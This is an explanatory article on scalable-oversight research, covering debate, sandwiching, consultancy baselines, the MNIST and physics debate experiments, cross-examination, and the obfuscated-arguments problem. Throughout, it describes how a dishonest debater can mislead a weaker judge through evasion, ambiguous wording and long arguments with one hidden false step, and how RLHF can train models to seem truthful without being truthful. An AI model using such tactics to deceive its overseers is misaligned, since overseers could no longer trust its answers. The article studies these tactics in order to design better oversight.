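# Debate and sandwiching experiments with strong language models

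## What are debate and sandwiching, and what do they require of a model?

Debate and sandwiching are two designs for studying *scalable oversight*, the AI safety problem of how people or weaker AI models can supervise a more knowledgeable AI system on tasks they cannot reliably check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning the judge's verdict. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model that is better than they are at some task, and experts who are better than the model check the result. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018, and Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021.

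Debate and sandwiching respond to a problem with how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted scores. This works when people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human raters could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. If they rated it anyway, the model would be trained on their mistakes too. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, argue that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, which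 it can do without being truthful.

How much help a supervisor needs depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image. Other tasks are beyond a person's ability but easy to recognise when done well, such as a robot doing a backflip. In harder cases, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out those flaws, but its objections may also be wrong, so someone has to challenge them in turn. At the limit, this becomes a debate between two systems that continues until the person has enough information to decide.

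### The rules of debate

The simplest version of the game has five rules.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

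The judge also needs an instruction, such as to pick the agent that told them the most useful true thing. The purpose of the arguing is to train the agents. After training, the system can stop at rule 2 and give its answer, on the theory that an agent will have learned to give good first answers because its opponents punished bad ones.

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that holds, a false statement is a liability, because the opponent can win by exposing it. Based on this claim, Irving and colleagues hope that at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, can find something close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting agents will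 be about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures, since developers might otherwise not use the method. The rules guarantee none of this. Whether lying is harder has to be tested in each setting, and the answer depends on the judge as well as the debaters.

In this game, unlike in a courtroom or a school debate, no one has to defend a falsehood, because each agent picks its own answer. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, whereas a speaker in competitive debating loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered.

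Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, but the judge cannot tell from that answer alone whether a better place exists. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice takes the lead by replying that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent resigns because it has nothing more to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure after Bob suggested Bali, having forgotten about the passport, and again after Alice's reply, not knowing about the expedited service.

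Neither agent lists all the considerations, such as the beaches in Bali or Alaska's pleasantly warm summers. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because dropping Alaska would have conceded that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This rule would be silly for two friends planning a trip, who would want to learn from each other as they talked. It makes sense only for agents that have trained long enough to open with their best answer.

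### Why one line of argument can be enough

The complete case for a destination is a tree in which each claim has several possible replies, and each reply has replies of its own. With ten options at each of six turns, the tree contains a million complete lines of argument. No judge will read that many, so a debate follows just one.

The one line of argument the judge sees can still be evidence about the rest, because the debaters chose it. A skilled debater who needed a stronger reply would have used one if it existed. So when a strong opponent attacks an answer at what looks like its weakest point and fails, the judge learns something about the points the opponent left alone. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go cannot evaluate an expert's opening move, but can watch two equally strong players finish the game and then count the score. This inference depends entirely on the players'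 skill, so one game between two novices is hardly any evidence about the opening move.

Irving and colleagues also give an example in which the reduction in the judge's work can be calculated exactly. The task is to count the primes below some very large number, $2^n$. The judge can test any single number quickly but cannot test all of them, so the debate reduces the problem to finding one false claim. Alice claims a total for the whole range and a total for its lower half, which fixes her total for the upper half by subtraction. If her overall total is wrong, her total for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob says which half is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way. They repeat this until the range contains a single number, which the judge tests.

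For example, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 primes | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 primes | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 primes | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
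| 14 to 15 | 1 prime | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge notes that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. If she had opened with the true count, her count for every half would have been correct and Bob would have had no winning reply. Each round halves the range, so $2^n$ numbers take $n$ rounds. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, of which there are about $10^{30}$, the judge needs to do a hundred rounds of addition and subtraction and test one number for primality.

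Bob needs far more than that. In the small case, only one half is false in each round, so a Bob who picked at random would choose the false half every time in only one debate out of sixteen. Over a hundred rounds, he would almost never do so. The judge can avoid counting only because Bob can count as well as Alice can, which is why Irving and colleagues want debaters of matched strength.

They generalise the example with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory different problems need. They replace the human with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. A judge that answers alone, $H(q)$, can solve problems in the class P. If someone else supplies a solution $x$ and the judge only checks it, the class is NP, written $\exists x.\, H(q,x)$, meaning that there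 is some $x$ the judge accepts. If an opponent can then respond with $y$, the question becomes whether Alice has a statement that survives every response, $\exists x \forall y.\, H(q,x,y)$, and each further turn adds another $\exists$ or $\forall$. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go.

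This means that a judge who can check only small things could, by following a perfect argument, get right answers to questions that would take astronomically long to work out directly. Irving and colleagues rightly call this only an analogy, since the theorem assumes optimal play and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. They do not expect practical training to produce agents that can solve everything in PSPACE, and they accept that no practical system can reach optimal play. Practical debate would therefore depend on play that is good but not optimal. They hope that debaters near the optimum would sometimes miss an argument but would not set out to mislead the judge, though they describe that hope as "far from a solid argument". The theorem supports the narrower claim that a weak judge does not by itself severely limit what a debate can settle.

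### Sandwiching and its three roles

Debate is a method of supervision. Sandwiching is a way to find out whether a method works, and researchers can apply it to debate or to anything else. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned Cotra's idea into a research programme with three roles:

- The **non-experts** understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge that they would need to do it, or to check it, on their own.
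- The **model** has most or all of that skill or knowledge but does not reliably apply it as people want.
- The **experts** can do the task and can judge whether somebody else has done it.

Their illustration, which comes from Cotra, is medical advice. A large language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also plenty of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. The question is whether people without medical training can get it to give only appropriate advice. They can try different prompts, retrain the model, or accept only answers it gives consistently and with reasonable evidence, but they are not allowed to ask a clinician or consult the medical literature.

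The test would be pointless if the non-experts could consult experts before they finish, because researchers want to prepare for systems that outperform the best human experts, and a method that depends on expert help would not work on those systems. But the non-experts cannot tell for themselves whether they succeeded or only believe that they did. Once they are satisfied, experts therefore review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under the experts' own careful supervision. If the method fails, the researchers can revise it and run the cycle again. They want a method that non-experts could apply correctly at the first attempt, without anyone checking the result.

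Because the experts only evaluate the results, a trustworthy answer key can replace them where one exists, as with multiple-choice questions. Bowman and colleagues do this in their experiment. The substitution makes the experiment somewhat less precise, since an answer key does not measure how well the model would have done under an expert's supervision.

Debate fits the test well because a debater on the wrong side has an incentive to present misleading evidence, so the non-expert faces an adversary even when the model is normally cooperative. Two other proposals from 2018 are also candidates. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions for the model to answer. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate a model with the help of an assistant model that they have trained in the same way.

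### What a method has to beat

A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time after a debate may have been helped by the debate, or may have known most of the answers already. The simplest comparison is therefore with *direct answering*, in which the judge answers the question with no debater or adviser. When the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, direct answering can be tested both without the text and with it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls a judge without the text "naive" and a judge with the text "expert", and treats their scores as the worst and best one could expect.

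The usual baseline for debate is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions, but no opponent replies. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, the adviser has an even chance of being assigned the right or the wrong answer. They also double the adviser's length limits so that the judge gets as much text per round as in a debate. They designed this setup as a worst case of RLHF, with one untrusted expert advising one person who cannot check the expert's claims. Because most other conditions are the same, a difference in results between debate and consultancy should come largely from the presence of an opponent.

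Consultancy is also a fairly weak baseline. The adviser is assigned the correct answer half the time, so a judge who simply trusts it will be right half the time, and no one would deploy an assistant that chose its answers at random. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline in their own comparison because of this 50/50 assignment.

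The alternative is *open consultancy*, in which the adviser chooses the answer it argues for. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposes that researchers use it instead of ordinary consultancy. In his version, training rewards the adviser for being convincing, and the answer it picks is the final answer. An adviser trained this way will pick the truth when the truth is easier to argue for, even if it would prefer to deceive, but it can pick the falsehood every time the falsehood is easier to argue for. The scheme therefore depends on whether true arguments are more convincing when a judge hears only one side. A commenter on Roger's post doubts that they are. One can write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either on its own, whereas a debate would present the two together.

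In another reply, someone who had worked on the consultancy experiments defends assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss. If an adviser with a free choice is right 90 per cent of the time, the judge can score 90 per cent by always agreeing, without supervising at all, which leaves little room for one method to do better than another. That seems a fair reason to use assigned answers when measuring what an opponent adds, but it is a weak reason to prefer debate in practice. Open consultancy is the harder and more useful comparison for that question. Kenton and colleagues compare it with *open debate*, in which one debater argues for the answer it chooses and the other has to argue the opposite side. Work on training has kept the older baselines. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with a judge who sees only the problem and a proposed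 answer.

To express how far a method gets, researchers often use the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. Burns and colleagues devised it for experiments in which a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor. They train a small model on correct answers and let it label new examples. They train a large model on those imperfect labels, and for comparison they also train a large model on correct answers. In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025):

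$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the small model's score, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's score after training on the small model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the large model's score after training on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks.

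In a debate, the baseline is the judge's unaided score, and the ceiling can be the score of a judge who has read the hidden text. If a judge scores 60 per cent alone, 90 per cent with the text and 75 per cent after a debate, the debate has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half of the gap. When the ceiling is only slightly above the baseline, a few lucky verdicts can change this ratio a lot. Ratios from studies that chose different ceilings are not comparable.

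### What the experiments ask of a model

Running these designs with AI systems takes three abilities, and a model can have one of them without the others.

A debater has to argue in ordinary language for an assigned side. The game in steps 1 to 5 above lets agents choose their answers, but experimenters usually assign them so that they can test whether an honest debater beats a dishonest one. In 2018, Irving and colleagues judged dialogue models to be far below human performance, so they tested the idea with images instead. A model must also be able to argue well for a false answer, because a judge's high accuracy would not prove much if the dishonest debater were weak. Kenton and colleagues warn that models trained to be honest may be handicapped in that role, and Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for debate to show its value.

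The debater or adviser must also have information that the judge lacks, and be able to withhold it. Experimenters can create this gap in information by hiding a text or picture from the judge, which Irving and colleagues describe as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The model still has to find the relevant passage and, when it is arguing for the wrong answer, avoid revealing the passage that would undermine its case. Kenton and colleagues object that the gap is artificial. Superhuman systems would presumably reason better than their judges as well as having read more, and hiding a text does not reproduce the difference in reasoning.

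Finally, sandwiching needs a model that outperforms non-experts at a real task. People can play the debaters in a debate experiment, as members of New York University's debate team did for Michael and colleagues, but no one can stand in for the model in sandwiching. The model must have knowledge that the participants lack, or it cannot help them, and it must be unreliable enough that they cannot just copy its answers. If it is better than every expert, the results can be scored only on a task with an independent answer key.

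## What could be tested before models could argue?

In 2018, researchers could not test debate as its inventors intended, because no model could argue well in language. AI systems were also weaker than people at most tasks, so there were few cases where a person would be supervising a more knowledgeable system. Irving and colleagues therefore tested debate on images that only the debaters could see. Researchers at OpenAI later tested it in language, with people instead of AI as the debaters.

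### The digit game

The only debates between machines in the 2018 paper were about MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits in white on black. The judge was a neural network classifier that Irving and colleagues trained to recognise digits from six pixels, chosen at random from the non-black ones. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time, and a second classifier, which saw four pixels, was right 48.2 per cent. The researchers then stopped training the judge. Training it during the debates would have required someone to supply the right answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

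In each game, one debater claims the true digit and the other claims a false one. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel until the judge has six (or four). The judge, a classifier, then scores every digit, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins. Neither debater can lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one can choose pixels that mislead. In an example that Irving and colleagues published alongside the paper, the digit is a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve to make the digit look like a 6. Bob wins by revealing pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

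Irving and colleagues chose the debaters' moves with Monte Carlo tree search instead of training the debaters. This method, used in game-playing programs, explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and ran the judge on each result. This approximates the best possible play, but it requires unlimited access to the judge, which no debater would have with a human. It also doesn't show whether training would lead to good play. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters trained by self-play might cycle between honesty and lying. Both might become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encountered any, and then lose to a debater that went back to lying.

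The table shows how often the honest debater won, next to the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, lie fixed in advance | Honest wins, lie not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The figures for a fixed lie are more impressive than an ordinary win rate because the honest debater got credit for an image only if the truth beat all nine possible lies, each in a separate game. The search is partly random, so a liar with nine attempts can win through one lucky game. Irving and colleagues therefore averaged three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater still won on 87.7 per cent of images with six pixels and 83.8 per cent with four.

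When the lie was not fixed, the dishonest debater won if the judge gave its top score to any wrong digit. Alice could first try to make a 5 look like a 6 and, once Bob had ruled that out, try another digit. Bob therefore had to guard against all nine wrong digits with his three pixels. When Alice had to name her lie first, he needed only the pixels that distinguished a 5 from a 6. Irving and colleagues connect this to their reason for thinking that short debates can work, which is that a debater who has to declare a position in advance leaves the opponent fewer arguments to answer.

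A fixed lie also reduced the advantage of moving second. With four pixels and no fixed lie, the honest debater won 51.0 per cent of the time when it moved first and 68.4 per cent when it moved second. With a fixed lie, the figures were 83.8 and 86.7 per cent.

Irving and colleagues' intuition is that honesty won because an image probably contains more pixels that are convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie, so even a selection half made by a liar is better than a random one. The lies that did win were mostly about 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, whereas the judge's errors on random pixels had no obvious pattern. This is probably because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The best way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to reveal a black gap where an 8 would have a stroke, and the rules did not allow that, so a seemingly harmless restriction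 on evidence can make particular lies harder to refute.

The experiment shows that two opponents can pick better evidence for a fixed judge than chance does, but it is much weaker evidence about argument. Unlike a statement, a pixel cannot be false or ambiguous, and a debater cannot use one to dodge a question. Irving and colleagues also worried that people would judge arguments by whether they already agreed with the conclusion, which the experiment could not test because the classifier has no prior opinion about the digit. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving says that it is more important to debate in language, because people use it to discuss abstract and moral questions. He saw two ways to test debate in language, which were to replace the machines with people or to shorten the debate to something models could manage, such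 as an answer followed by a single objection that points to the faulty phrase.

### Cat or dog

The 2018 paper also describes a game for people, which OpenAI put on a prototype website. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. One argues for the correct animal and the other for the wrong one. They can say anything, true or false, and draw rectangles that the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater can also reveal one pixel per game, and these pixels are the only evidence the judge can trust.

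Being able to reveal one pixel lets the debaters settle many facts without revealing anything, provided that both understand the game. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob knows it is not, he can reveal the spot and win. If he doesn't use his pixel, he has in effect admitted that she is right.

In a typical game, Alice honestly says that the picture shows a cat and that a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, has to explain the green, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further claims about the surrounding area, until they disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it.

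Staff at OpenAI played the game informally and found that lying was extremely difficult as long as the players knew what they were doing. They left formal experiments for later, so there is no win rate to compare with the results for digits. Making up a detailed false picture is hard work, so they usually had to help the liar by limiting how quickly the judge could ask for information.

That difficulty makes the honest side's success hard to interpret. If a judge gave each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, the honest player would do much better. An AI system might invent details as easily as it reports them, so the honest side may have been winning only because people are slower at inventing details than reporting them. An outside player, writing under the name Vaniver, was more optimistic about debate after several games but also worried that it worked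 only because these were toy examples, according to Shah (2018) in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*.

### People in place of models

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, made the case for using human debaters more generally. Whether debate works depends partly on whether machines can learn to argue well and partly on whether people can judge arguments well. Researchers can study the judges before machines can argue well, by having two people debate in front of a third. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" method in research on computer interfaces, in which a person plays the part of a machine, except that here everyone knows the debaters are human. Irving and Askell also expected findings about judges to outlast any particular training method, because the algorithms might change but people would not.

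Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Judges who can follow an argument and change their minds would become more accurate than they could be alone, but judges who welcome statements that fit their prejudices would train debaters to supply them. If so, there may be a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm, and nobody knew whether most people were above it. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train unusually good judges, as Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals.

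A fair test needs a task that meets several conditions:

- The experimenters know the right answer, but a wrong one sounds plausible.
- The debaters know more than the judge.
- Neither debater can prove their answer outright within the time or word limit.
- The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw.
- The judge cannot spot the liar from their tone of voice, eye contact or hesitation.

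These conditions conflict. A question hard enough to fool a judge may have no agreed answer, and the experts who can debate it may be bad at lying. A chemist, for example, has practice explaining chemistry but not inventing a coherent false account of it. Irving and Askell feared that such experiments would mostly err by making a method look sound when it isn't. They trusted negative results more than positive ones because they expected alignment to get harder as systems become more capable. That seems right for failures that come from the judge, though a failure could also come from an honest debater who argued badly. Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

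A few informal debates between experts had already produced mixed results. One was about whether the complexity class P is probably equal to BPP, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve quickly if it may make random choices and occasionally be wrong. The judge hardly spoke, because the organisers wanted a written transcript they could show to other people without revealing who was lying. The judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake but never learned of it.

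In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding inputs that make a logical formula true. Experts believe this takes exponential time, although nobody has proved it. The liar claimed to have a fast algorithm, and the honest debater pressed for its exact steps. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The honest debater used theirs to establish that the probabilities in a quantum system always sum to 1, then showed that the liar's algorithm violated this after a single step. The judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the liar.

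With one debate of each kind, this is only a lesson in design, but Irving took it seriously. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he said it had been a mistake for the 2018 design to keep the judge silent until the end, because judges need to ask for clarification and say what they currently think. He expected trained debaters to invite this, because a debater who discovers a misunderstanding early still has time to change strategy. He also said that, four years after the proposal, he had still not implemented long, multi-round debates with language models.

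### The physics debates of 2019

The most sustained work with human debaters took place at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* describes how Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, and changed the rules to stop it. Barnes, whom Irving had hired to run the human experiments, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this. The work is useful evidence of how debates fail, but weaker evidence of how often they succeed.

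The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. The debaters understood the physics well, but the judges did not. The team dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed the right answer but nobody on the team could explain it, so the debaters could only have argued about the videos.

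At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before reading anything, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The second baseline is close to what later studies call consultancy. But the workers rushed, and even clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question did not reliably find the truth.

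The team then gave up the statistical comparison and set a stricter target. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and it should be clear to all participants that lying is a disadvantage. A method that beats a baseline by a few points might do so because the liars were unskilled. Irving later wrote that this "high standard for efficacy" distinguished Barnes's experiments from some that followed.

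### Evasions and the rules against them

The free-form debates failed because the dishonest debater could avoid being specific. The honest debater is supposed to find the flaw in an argument and narrow the debate until the judge can see it, but the dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with new ones. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added an unrelated question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points.

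The team made the debate recursive to stop a liar from changing the subject. The debaters pick one disputed claim, and the next round is only about that claim. Then they pick a smaller claim within it, and so on. The judge decides who won the last round, and that settles the debate.

This raises the problem of who picks the claim. The judge would have to guess, since two physicists may each say that the other has made a mistake. The debaters know which mistake is real, but a liar who can choose freely will steer the debate towards something irrelevant and force a draw. Barnes told Filan about a solution in which whoever chooses loses a small part of their score each time. An honest debater can choose several times and still come out ahead, because the search ends at a real flaw and a win makes up for the lost points. A liar facing a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw.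 The team's written rules made things harder for the honest side by letting the dishonest debater choose.

Another trick depended on speaking first. The liar would break the problem down in a misleading way and then fill in the parts with statements that were individually true. The honest debater could only attack this framework and never got to present a better one. The team therefore made the two sides symmetrical. With this change, a round ran as follows:

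1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, with two to four claims in at most 250 characters.
2. Both write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the final dispute.

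Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. A judge could then accept anything on which both sides agreed, and could look for evidence of a lie without weighing two whole arguments. If honesty wins under that assumption, two debaters playing as well as possible will both be honest. But the team also saw a risk that, in training, a judge who rewards only complete honesty would give a model no reason to become slightly less dishonest.

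### Cross-examination

The new structure made a different evasion easier. When a round covers one small claim in 250 characters, the claim loses its context and its wording can become ambiguous. Suppose a liar says that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the count of two is right, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the two counts can be added, but the count of two is wrong because only 7 remains. The liar can use whichever meaning defends the part under attack.

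In the physics debates, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water once the air has gone, or the ice and air together, whose displacement does not change. The premise is true only of the ice alone, but the conclusion follows only if the iceberg includes the air. This was hard to point out in a few words, and doing so did not reliably convince the judge.

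In the digit game, the liar had lost this kind of freedom by having to name a digit in advance. Barnes first tried to do the same with language by having debaters write down at the start every claim they might need. This could not work, because nobody can foresee every question an opponent might ask. A conversation with Chelsea Voss led to the solution, *cross-examination*. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from just after the opponent wrote the disputed words. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it always says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the conclusion. If it always includes the air, the honest debater attacks the premise. If the answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge two that contradict each other. The questioning takes place outside the main debate,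 so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

Barnes and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised setting with perfect players, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that computer scientists believe is larger. NEXP contains problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. In practice, they said only that the rule seemed promising in several examples, and did not claim that it had brought judges up to the 90 per cent target.

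Cross-examination is also awkward to test on people because, unlike models, they can't be saved and copied. One substitute was to go back whenever a debater gave a surprising answer, make them commit to it and replay the debate from there. This works only if both players act in good faith. In another version, which the team had not tried, each debater would have a partner waiting outside the room. If one debater, Alice, thought the other, Bob, had changed his meaning, Bob's partner would answer the same question without having seen the later rounds. Alice's partner would then try to tell the two answers apart, and a correct guess would win the debate. A commenter noticed that a team with less than an even chance of winning should always make this challenge, since a blind guess is right half the time.

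None of these rules deals with obfuscated arguments, in which even the honest debater cannot find the flaw. The team worked on that problem next.

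## Can a debater win with an argument that nobody can check?

The rules from the physics debates force a dishonest debater to stay on the subject and keep to one meaning of each word, but they do not help an honest debater who cannot find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which nearly every step was sound. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, so some step had to be wrong too, but could not say which one. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

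The judge cannot tell whether a long argument is correct from the opposing debater's failure to find a flaw, because someone attacking a correct argument can also claim that it contains a mistake they cannot locate. Checking a single step rarely helps, since almost every step of an obfuscated argument is right, as is every step of a correct one.

### One false step in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, P. She picks another statement, Q, which is as likely to be true as false and which neither debater can settle. She then makes two claims:

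1. If Q is true, then P is true.
2. If claim 1 is true, then P is true.

Together these imply P, so one of them must be false. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So claim 1 is false if Q is true, and otherwise claim 2 is. Bob can see that Alice has made exactly one false claim, but he can't tell which without working out whether Q is true. When he challenges one of them, Alice defends it the same way with a new Q.

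| Rounds | Claims Alice has to state | Steps in the full argument | Chance that a given step is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 99.9999% |

Over ten rounds, Bob has to guess ten times which of two claims is false. He reaches the one false step in only one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge examines a sound step and sides with Alice.

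In the earlier example of counting primes, Bob won because he could count as well as Alice and always knew which half was wrong. He loses that ability in a debate with the same structure about the factors of RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long. A quick test shows that this number is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. If Alice says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number.

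Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work in a real debate. Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is far harder than checking the proof behind the quick test, so his failure to produce a factor means little. They worried more about arguments that give the judge no such hint.

### The evidence from physics

As far as they could tell, Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments of that kind for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The subclaim should probably be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If it is false and the judge accepts it anyway, it should be substantial enough to support the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough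 false assumptions to defend almost anything. The researchers wrote trees of such claims for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except by going through every claim.

A judge could not reject arguments for being long, because the honest ones were long too. One honest argument tree already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. At the ends of its branches, the probabilities the two debaters gave differed by at most about 100 per cent against 96. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a statement in physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

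Someone who understands the physics can still fail to find the error, because experts often know an answer through a shortcut or a feel for problems acquired by solving many of them, and neither necessarily helps with an argument that takes a different route. A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the honest debater's reasons might amount to a sense that one approach makes a problem messy and another keeps it clean, which a judge without that experience has no way to check.

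This evidence shows that such arguments exist, but gives little indication of how common or effective they are. The team built its examples on purpose and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In free-form debates, it was less clear that obfuscation helped the dishonest side, which could use easier tricks such as evasion and ambiguity.

### The assumption that fails

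The theorems that connect debate to the classes PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob would settle every Q, or check all million steps, and find the flaw. Irving and others pointed out that perfect play might be impossible for any real debater. Years later, Barnes and Christiano reported that people ran into this difficulty while arguing in ordinary language.

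It also undermines the reason for trusting a single line of argument. A strong opponent's failure to break the argument was supposed to give the judge evidence about the whole tree, but it gives hardly any if the opponent could not have found the flaw anyway. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with debaters limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in the class MA. These problems have proofs of manageable length that a checker can verify quickly, possibly by making random choices. But if the proof is that short, the debaters could write it all down and have a model trained to imitate a human check every line.

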